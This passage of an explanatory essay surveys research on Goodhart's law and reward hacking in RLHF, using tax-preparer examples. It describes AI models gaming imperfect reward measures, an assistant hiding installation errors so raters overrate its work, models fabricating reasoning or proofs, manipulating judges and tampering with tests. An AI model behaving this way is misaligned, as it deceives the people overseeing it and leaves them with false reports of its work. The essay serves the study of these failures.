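With a flat fee, the client can ask for five hours on deductions and five on checking, and get a tax return worth $500. If she adds a bonus of 1% of the refund, an hour on deductions earns the preparer an extra $2 and an hour on checking earns nothing extra. The preparer then spends all ten hours on deductions, which doubles the added refund but makes the return worthless. A bigger bonus might persuade the preparer to work an eleventh hour, but that hour would go to deductions too.

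This is an argument for rules like the US ban on refund-based fees, but a flat fee helps only if nothing else rewards large refunds. A tax preparer who wants the client back next year has a reason to favour a large refund however the fee is set.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. In a tax office, one preparer could earn a commission for finding deductions while a colleague on a salary checks the facts. The colleague would need the power to remove false claims.

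RLHF has no wage, so the nearest equivalent of the flat fee is to stop training after imitation. The sudden collapse at a 1% bonus probably has no counterpart in RLHF. The collapse happens because the preparer is indifferent between the tasks, so even the smallest bonus moves all her time to the rewarded one. In RLHF, the KL penalty makes changes gradual, so a weak reward shifts the model's probabilities only a little.

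### Actions that move the measure

Refund size does not reward useful work such as checking facts, and it can reward harmful work such as claiming a child who lives elsewhere. George Baker's 1992 paper on performance measurement gives a way to think about both problems. Baker's worker knows the circumstances of each job and the employer does not, so she can work hardest where her effort raises the measure most, whether or not that helps the employer much. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that effort in different circumstances is mathematically the same as effort on different tasks.

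A simple version has two actions. A unit of effort on action $i$ changes the goal by $f_i$ and the measure by $g_i$. The worker's cost is half the square of her effort on each action, and she earns $b$ for each unit of the measure. She will put $b g_i$ of effort into action $i$, because beyond that point more effort costs her more than it earns. The rate that gives the most value after her costs is

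$$b^* = \frac{f_1 g_1 + f_2 g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2}$$

Suppose finding real deductions raises both the refund and the quality of the return by 1, while stretching claims raises the refund by 1 and lowers quality by 0.5. The best rate is then $(1-0.5)/2 = 0.25$. If stretching claims lowered quality by 1, the best rate would be zero. If the measure responded only to real deductions, the best rate would be 1, and the gain after costs would be eight times as large as in the first case.

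A measure is a good proxy only if the actions that raise it also advance the goal. A measure can fail this test even if it tracked the goal closely in past data. Suppose careful tax preparers have always produced larger refunds because they missed fewer deductions. That record doesn't show what happens when a preparer starts exaggerating claims, because none of the preparers in it did so. A reward model has the same weakness when it scores answers unlike those that raters compared.

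### Optimising an incomplete objective

In the economists' models, the employer chooses the pay scheme with the worker's reaction in mind. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when someone gives a machine an incomplete objective and lets it pursue that objective indefinitely.

In the model, the world has $L$ features, each of which the person would like to increase. The features draw on shared resources, so at some point raising one means lowering another. The person can include only some of them in the proxy. The machine then changes the world step by step to increase the proxy, which rises as far as the resources allow, or without limit if nothing stops it.

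Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true goal is the sum of these four features, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table follows a site that starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being. The starting values are invented, and no feature can fall below zero.

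| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first. Because the limit applies to squares, each extra point takes more resources the higher a feature already is. At the start, giving up one point of diversity frees enough resources to raise revenue by about 2.7 points. That advantage is gone once all four features reach 5, and after that the site loses more than it gains. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 1% while the true goal falls by 12%.

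Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The resulting harm can be limited. In the website example, the true goal never falls below 14.1, because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The true goal can fall below any given level only if at least one missing feature can fall far enough.

The stronger result also depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose there are only two features, the true goal is their sum, and the sum can be at most 10. A machine that maximises the first feature can keep taking from the second, but the total stays at 10 and the person loses nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such cases by requiring that, for every threshold, the possible worlds with at least that much true value form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any large enough change must make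 the world either impossible or bad. This condition tends to hold when each feature has diminishing returns, or when each further increase in a feature uses more resources than the last, and both are common.

Under these conditions, the harm comes from the shared resources and from optimising to the limit. If a better ranking method raised revenue and well-being together, the true goal could improve even though the proxy ignored well-being. Some qualities of a language model's answers, such as sounding certain and admitting doubt, compete as the theorem requires, while others, such as clarity and accuracy, often improve together. RLHF also stops well short of the limit, because developers end training and penalise divergence from the starting model. InstructGPT's gains are what one would expect early in optimisation, but the theorem gives no way to tell how close a given model is to the limit.

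Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. In the first, the machine leaves the features missing from the proxy exactly as they were, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true goal. But a website that already uses all its resources cannot raise revenue and engagement while holding diversity and well-being at 7. It is also hard to make a machine avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

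The person could instead update the proxy as conditions change, including at each stage the features that currently give the most value for the resources they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, when she should stop. This works if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to react. If the machine can be wasteful, it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and her best guarantee is to switch it off immediately.

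Combining the two approaches gives the best result in theory. The person lets the machine trade the most valuable feature against the least valuable one while holding the others fixed, then picks a new pair. On the website, the machine would first trade revenue against diversity until both reached 5, then engagement against well-being. The true goal would then reach its maximum of 20. But to choose the pairs, the person has to know how much each feature matters at each moment, including those she found too hard to measure.

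### Raters who see part of the work

An employer without a good objective measure can ask a supervisor to judge the work. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that such judgements and objective measures can reinforce each other. RLHF also relies on judgement, but a rater can judge only what she sees, and a language model that searches the web or runs software does much of its work out of the user's view.

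Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what RLHF rewards when the rater sees only part of the model's work, such as a log file. Let $G$ be the true value of everything the model did. The rater forms a belief about what she can't see and arrives at an expected value, $G_{\text{obs}}$. If $G_{\text{obs}}$ is larger than $G$, she has overestimated the work. Let $J$ be the average of $G$ under a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is the one whose work looks best to the rater on average.

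Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the truly best one. It shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the best policy does and leads her to overestimate its work by more. It shows overjustification if it leads her to underestimate its work by less than the best policy does, but is truly worse. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave household examples of both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. In the example of deceptive inflation, a child who wants to go out and play sweeps the dirt under the couch. In the example of overjustification, he keeps carrying his broom through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him working.

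If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't among those that look best, at least one of the two failures must occur. The reason is short. Writing $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average overestimate and underestimate,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$ (deceptive inflation) or a lower $E^-$ (overjustification).

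In their example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point to the user and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the error message. Suppose attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure.

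| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6, or −5. The rater sees a log with only the drivers in it and averages −5 with the 1 point for stopping, which gives −2. Success is worth 11, so hiding errors appears to average 4.5 when it really averages 3, and RLHF therefore selects for it. The rater would have to be more than five-sixths sure that such a log conceals a failure to remove the incentive. Her suspicion would also make an assistant that honestly stops after the drivers look much worse than it is.

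The example of overjustification uses two other packages, Python and NumPy. Python is worth 1 point and NumPy 5, and a failed attempt to install NumPy loses 1. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy doesn't appear in it. The assistant can switch on a detailed log, which takes 1 point from the user if the installation succeeds. As before, attempts succeed half the time. When the log mentions only Python, the rater thinks there is just a 10% chance that NumPy was installed without being logged.

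| After installing Python, the assistant | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| tries NumPy with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| tries NumPy with the detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| stops | 1.0 | 1.5 |

RLHF selects the detailed log, and the user loses half a point on average to a display she didn't want. A more trusting rater would not solve the problem. If she believes a quiet success is more than 30% likely, the assistant does best by stopping after installing Python and letting her assume that NumPy is there too. The default log, which is actually best, is never selected at any level of trust, because it looks the same as stopping when the installation succeeds and shows an error when it fails.

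Lang and colleagues confirmed both choices in small simulations with an artificial rater. They then gave the learning procedure an exact description of the rater's beliefs, so that it could allow for what she had not seen. This produced the truly best action in three of the four settings, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that greatly overvalues the case with error messages switched off fits her choices as well as the correct one does, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

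"Deceptive" here describes the policy's effect on the rater's beliefs, and Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately makes no claim about the agent's internal reasoning. Filan objected that if the truly best policy happens to keep the person unusually well informed, a policy that merely explains less could count as deceptive. Emmons said they had considered letting people compare against a policy other than the best one, but thought this would be too easy to misuse, and he believed the theorem would no longer hold. Filan also suggested that overjustification can be useful, since someone worried about an AI system's mistakes may gladly accept some loss in performance for the extra information.

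### Assumptions about the people involved

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows what each kind of effort is worth but cannot measure some of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person also knows the true goal but cannot write all of it down. Their main theorem requires nothing else of her, because she sets the proxy once and then only watches. The theorem therefore applies widely, but it leaves out the raters, whose comparisons produce the proxy in RLHF. Fixing the problem by updating the proxy requires far more of the person.

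Lang and colleagues model an idealised rater. She imagines every course of events that could have produced what she sees, gives each a probability, averages their values and chooses by the same formula that reward models use. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not this thorough. They call their assumptions about her choices optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also cite experiments in which RLHF taught models to mislead raters who had limited time or information, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on an ideal rater.

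The analysis may be too pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that the rater's beliefs stay fixed while the model trains. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaved would, on average, neither overrate nor underrate its work. Real raters fall between these two extremes. A rater who has caught the assistant hiding errors will be more suspicious next time, and one who can open the installed software does not have to rely on the log. The numbers in the examples therefore illustrate how the incentive arises but do not measure how often it would persist in practice.

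The analysis also leaves out cases where the model tells the rater how well it did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells her they are growing. The analysis does not cover raters who see answers in full and still prefer the worse one, perhaps because it is longer or agrees with them. Showing them more of the model's work would not correct that mistake.

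## Theory: errors in a measure and how hard it is optimised

Even a rater who reads a whole answer can misjudge it, and the reward model adds its own errors. These errors would matter little if developers only used the scores to grade a random batch of answers, because overrated and underrated answers would roughly cancel out. But optimisation favours answers with high scores, whether they are good or overrated.

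### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each can occur in tax preparation.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse, in which the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure is probably overrated. This happened to the client who filed the draft with the largest refund out of ten honest drafts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

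In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range in which it and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary tax returns, a larger refund may well indicate a more careful preparer, but a refund larger than the client's yearly wages is more likely to indicate invented claims.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. People who keep good records may get both larger refunds and more accurate returns. A client could also get a larger refund by asking her employer to withhold more tax from her wages, but her return would be no more accurate.

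In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the measure for their own ends. For example, a tax preparer who knows that clients compare refunds may inflate one by claiming a child who lives elsewhere. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. The catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

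One case can involve several of these mechanisms, but they need different responses. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score by the error it probably contains. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since the system may behave much as before until optimisation passes some point, then change sharply.

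### Proxies that are always safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however someone optimises it. Write $U$ for the proxy score of an output, $V$ for its true value, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average under policy $\pi$. The proxy and the goal are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V]$$

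Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the average proxy and lower the average goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Almost no proxy is unhackable when policies can act at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the goal is constant, or if the two rank every policy identically. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) A constant proxy gives nothing to optimise, and one that ranks every policy as the goal does is as good as the goal itself.

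An invented tax office with three ways of working shows why.

| Way of working | Average proxy | Average true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 2 | 6 |
| Thorough | 10 | 10 |

The proxy and the goal rank the three ways of working in the same order, so switching to one with a higher proxy always raises the goal too. Now suppose the office chooses at random for each client, working thoroughly 40% of the time and carelessly 60%. Switching from standard work to this mixture raises the average proxy from 2 to 4 but lowers the average goal from 6 to 4.

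Standard work lies a fifth of the way from careless to thorough on the proxy's scale and three fifths of the way on the goal's. Any mixture of careless and thorough work that is between 20% and 60% thorough therefore ranks above standard work on the proxy but below it on the goal. Such reversals would be impossible only if every policy lay at the same fraction of the way on both scales, and the proxy and the goal would then rank all policies identically.

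This argument works for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues needed a different proof for policies that choose afresh at every step. That proof also covers any set of policies with "volume", meaning that the set contains some policy and all slight variations on that policy. Two such sets are the policies that score within a small margin of the best on the proxy and the policies within a given KL divergence of a starting model. A KL limit therefore does not make a proxy unhackable, although it may keep the harm small.

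Some proxies can still be useful despite the theorem, because people often choose from a finite list. A client choosing among three finished tax returns, for example, cannot file 40% of one and 60% of another. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every goal has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the goal's ranking.

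They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible combinations, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Small mistakes about value can also be safe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally never reverses a ranking. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the first two rooms together above the third alone. The owner has to know roughly what the rooms are worth to tell whether the proxy is safe.

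A hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The definition of hackability given by Skalse and colleagues does not account for how much the true reward falls, or whether training would ever move between the two policies being compared. It also includes behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest counting how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, or ignoring reversals below some size. Still, they consider learned reward functions almost certainly hackable, and advise developers to check a trained policy before deploying it.

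### How large the errors can be

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the size of the errors. It writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and examines what happens to $V$ as selection pushes $U$ higher.

The simplest case has $V$ and $X$ independent, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Among outputs that score exactly $t$, the average true value is then

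$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = t] = \frac{t}{2}$$

The true value and the error have the same distribution and add up to the score $t$, so on average each contributes half. An output with a score of 6 is worth 3 on average, but choosing a higher-scoring output still gives a better one on average. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the true value would average only a tenth of the score, but it would still rise with the score. Bayes' rule can correct the overestimate, but it shrinks every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which output ranks highest.

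*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* argues that even weak optimisation of a measure makes missing the target more likely. In the normal case, this is true only in the sense that the result falls short of its score, because the result still keeps improving on the goal itself.

The improvement depends on how rare extreme values are in a normal distribution. In a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above 4 are also above 5, so a very high score is unlikely to come from error alone. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If that chance is $1/x^3$, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of those above 100 are also above 101. When the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, a very high score usually comes from one huge error on an ordinary output.

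The next table compares normally distributed error with an invented case in which 99% of scores are exactly right and 1% are 10 points too high. The goal has a standard normal distribution in both cases. Each entry is the goal's average value among outputs that reach the minimum score.

| Minimum score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, rare large error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
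| 2 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.01 |

With mild selection, the measure that is nearly always right does better. At a minimum score of 4, that measure is almost useless, because about 997 of every 1,000 qualifying outputs have the 10-point error. In this example, selection would start to help again above 10, where the error alone is no longer enough for an output to qualify, but a heavy-tailed error has no such upper limit.

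Kwa and colleagues proved the general result for cases where the goal and the error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's average value returns to its starting point as the minimum score rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average value grows without limit as the minimum score rises.

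They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", though it means only that the optimisation has gained nothing. Independence guarantees that selection cannot lower the average goal below its starting value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They too found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

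### Why a KL penalty may not help

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to guard against reward hacking. But KL divergence depends on probabilities, not scores, so a small change in probability can add little to the penalty even when it introduces an enormous error.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000 when ordinary answers score close to zero. Raising that answer's probability to 1% and shrinking all the others in proportion costs

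$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08$$

in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Best-of-ten sampling costs up to 1.4. Yet this change adds about 100 points to the average score. The other 99% of answers are the same as before, so the average goal hardly moves.

Under the penalised objective in RLHF, a policy would score higher by going much further and giving the worthless answer every time. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 13.8 nats, so even with $\beta = 100$ the penalty would be only about 1,400 points, against a gain of 10,000.

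Kwa and colleagues' proof generalises the 1% example. It uses a policy that raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above some level $t$ to a fixed multiple of $1/t$. If that probability is exactly $1/t$, the average score rises by roughly a point or more, however high $t$ is. The tail of the score distribution determines how much KL divergence from the original model this requires.

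| Chance that a score exceeds $t$ | Cost in nats at $t = 100$ | Cost in nats at $t = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| $e^{-t}$ (exponential) | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| Standard normal | 50 | 5,000 |

When the tail is heavy, the KL divergence from the starting model falls towards zero as $t$ grows. Policies can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score and still be almost indistinguishable from the starting model by this measure.

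Training may not find those policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which could still improve the goal. But they expect the average goal to end up close to that of the starting model if developers hold the divergence near a fixed target. Capping the score rules out this kind of failure, because no answer can then score 10,000. However, a cap creates a new error where the goal itself has rare, huge values. For example, a share-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for any loss beyond the cap, however large.

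### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but this matters less because no developer would start RLHF from a model that writes random tokens.

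Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only 2.24, and Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the starting model and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

This is some evidence that these reward models don't have the enormous, easily reached errors of the example. But the tests covered only two fairly small models, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The tests also measured whole scores, because nobody knew the true values needed to separate out the errors. Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors, but not as proof.

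With light tails and an error independent of the goal, overoptimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues measured it in their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and the goal are not independent. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails than the open models.

In the tax example, the error in the measure is very unlikely to be independent of the quality of the work. A false claim raises the refund above the correct figure and makes the return worse, so large errors come with poor work. The same would be true of an answer that gains points by sounding certain when it should express doubt. With this kind of dependence, optimisation can push the goal below its starting value even when the error has no heavy tail.

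Even a dependence that looks harmless can remove the benefit. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, $V$ has a standard normal distribution. The score is exactly right when $V$ is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all very high scores go to mediocre outputs. A score of 10 requires either an output ten standard deviations above the mean or a mediocre output with an error of about five standard deviations, and the second is far more common. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average $V$ as 0. It should be 1, because mediocre outputs with $V$ close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but their conclusion still holds. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 at every level of quality, the average $V$ would rise without limit. Making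 the measure more accurate for the best outputs has therefore made it worse for selection.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that doesn't assume independence.

### Correlation under a starting policy

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost every proxy is hackable, even one equal to minus the true goal. Few people would call the result of optimising that proxy reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition that sets a minimum standard for proxies and specifies how bad the result must be to count.

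They use the starting policy for both. In their definition, a proxy must be positively correlated with the goal over what the starting policy does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\frac{U-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[U]}{\sigma_U}\cdot\frac{V-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[V]}{\sigma_V}\right] = \rho > 0$$

Here $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the score and the true value under the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower average true value than the starting policy.

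A very high correlation between score and true value does not prevent this. Suppose a starting model gives a poor answer half the time, with a score and true value of 0, and a good answer almost half the time, with a score and true value of 1. Once in a million times, it gives a strange answer with a score of 10 and a true value of −10. The correlation is 0.999 because the strange answer is too rare to affect it much. The policy with the highest average score always gives the strange answer, so the average true value falls from 0.5 to −10.

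Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the goal is short journeys for everyone. When the self-driving cars drove as people do, higher average speed went with shorter journeys. After training on speed alone, they blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other cars waited indefinitely to join it. In all five tasks, including an RLHF task where the goal was a larger reward model's score, the proxy was correlated with the goal at first, but training on the proxy made performance on the goal worse than it was at the start.

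The definition also leads to a guarantee. If $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in average score and average goal from the starting policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of new to old probabilities, minus one, whereas KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. If the correlation is 0.8 and the score has risen by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees that the goal has risen by at least half a standard deviation when the divergence is 1. When the divergence is 4, it no longer guarantees any improvement.

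Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare outputs than KL divergence. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence but about 100 of chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues used this result to design a training penalty. To apply the guarantee exactly, a developer would have to estimate the correlation using true values for a sample of the starting model's answers. That sample would probably contain none of the one-in-a-million answers.

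*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Under this definition, an RLHF policy can improve a great deal, lose most of that improvement to overoptimisation and still not count as reward hacking.

### Following the proxy into a wall

The goal can rise and then fall even without random noise or an extreme error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain this pattern with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies can't be negative, so the possible policies fill a shape with flat walls. The proxy and the goal each have a direction of fastest increase inside that shape. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving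 in the proxy's direction at first raises the goal as well. When the path meets a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, and the new direction may lower the goal.

A hypothetical tax office prepares three kinds of return. A careless return has a score of 0 and a true value of 0, an honest one has a score of 2 and a true value of 6, and an inflated one has a score of 3 and a true value of 4. The office starts with equal shares of each kind and changes those shares in whatever direction raises the average score fastest.

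| Stage | Careless | Honest | Inflated | Average score | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| First wall | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 4.80 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 4.00 |

At first, inflated returns mostly replace careless ones, which improves the office's work. Once no careless returns remain, inflated returns can only replace honest ones, and the goal falls. Under KL-penalised training, the average goal would rise and fall more smoothly. As $\beta$ decreases, it climbs to about 4.4 near $\beta = 1$ and then declines towards 4.

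The office example also shows how the definitions differ. Skalse and colleagues would call its proxy hackable, and Karwowski and colleagues would count the fall from 4.8 to 4. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking, because 4 is still better than the starting value of 3.33.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that someone who knows the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most $\theta$ can avoid any fall in the goal. She has to stop as soon as the score's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the gain with no wall in the way. In the tax office the angle is about 38 degrees, so $\sin\theta$ is 0.62. Along the first wall, the score rises only 0.33 times as fast as before, so she should stop at the wall, where the goal is highest.

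The rule is cautious because it guards against every goal within the angle. Even if the score were a perfect measure, someone who knew only that the angle was at most 38 degrees would stop at 2.6 and miss the possible 3. If the real angle is larger than 38 degrees, the guarantee no longer holds.

Karwowski and colleagues tested all this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random mazes of states, with randomly generated goals and proxies. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of world. The 19.3% reflects how they generated the worlds and is not a good estimate of how often overoptimisation occurs in RLHF. Nobody can list all the possible outputs of a language model, and even in small worlds they had to approximate the path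 because computing it exactly took too long.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three forces in a broader account called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Compression reduces a goal with many aspects, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a simple score, so different behaviours can score the same. For example, a flawed judge might give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Amplification is the pressure that training puts on the policy to produce outputs that the score overrates. Co-adaptation happens when developers update the reward model and the policy in turn, and the two end up with the same blind spots.

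*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a single number can preserve the ordering a task needs, so compression is not enough to cause hacking. Equal scores also don't by themselves favour the fabricated proof over the valid one. Hacking needs another cause, and Wang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are easier for a model to find than good work.

When Wang and colleagues set out the hypothesis, they give no way to measure compression and make no numerical prediction. The direction of some predicted effects can be tested. Hacking should increase with optimisation pressure and decrease when the score captures more of the goal, but the older theories imply much the same.

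The claim about co-adaptation is more distinctive. The hypothesis predicts that a reward model's blind spots will often become stable even as developers retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, which might be expected to remove them. Researchers could check this by tracking individual scoring errors through several rounds of retraining. They could also test Wang and colleagues' claim that more capable models move from exploiting surface features, such as length, to fabricating reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests. But "often" allows many exceptions, and the hypothesis includes no capability threshold for each change, so for now it is more useful for classifying cases than for predicting them.

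## Experiments with a known true score

The investigators who posed as taxpayers could measure each preparer's error because they had worked out the correct refund beforehand. Most answers from a language model have no correct score, and paying people to rate enough of them to trace a whole curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using another model's scores to define what counts as a good answer.

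### A model in place of the raters

The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true goal. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept back a tenth for testing. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

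Next they optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They tracked the proxy and gold scores as optimisation pressure increased, but optimised only for the proxy score. They set the starting policy's average to zero on both scales, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

On average, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Scores on single questions follow this pattern much less closely. For example, these are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

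| Answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions, so they cannot tell a developer whether a particular answer is overrated.

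### How far best-of-n moves a model

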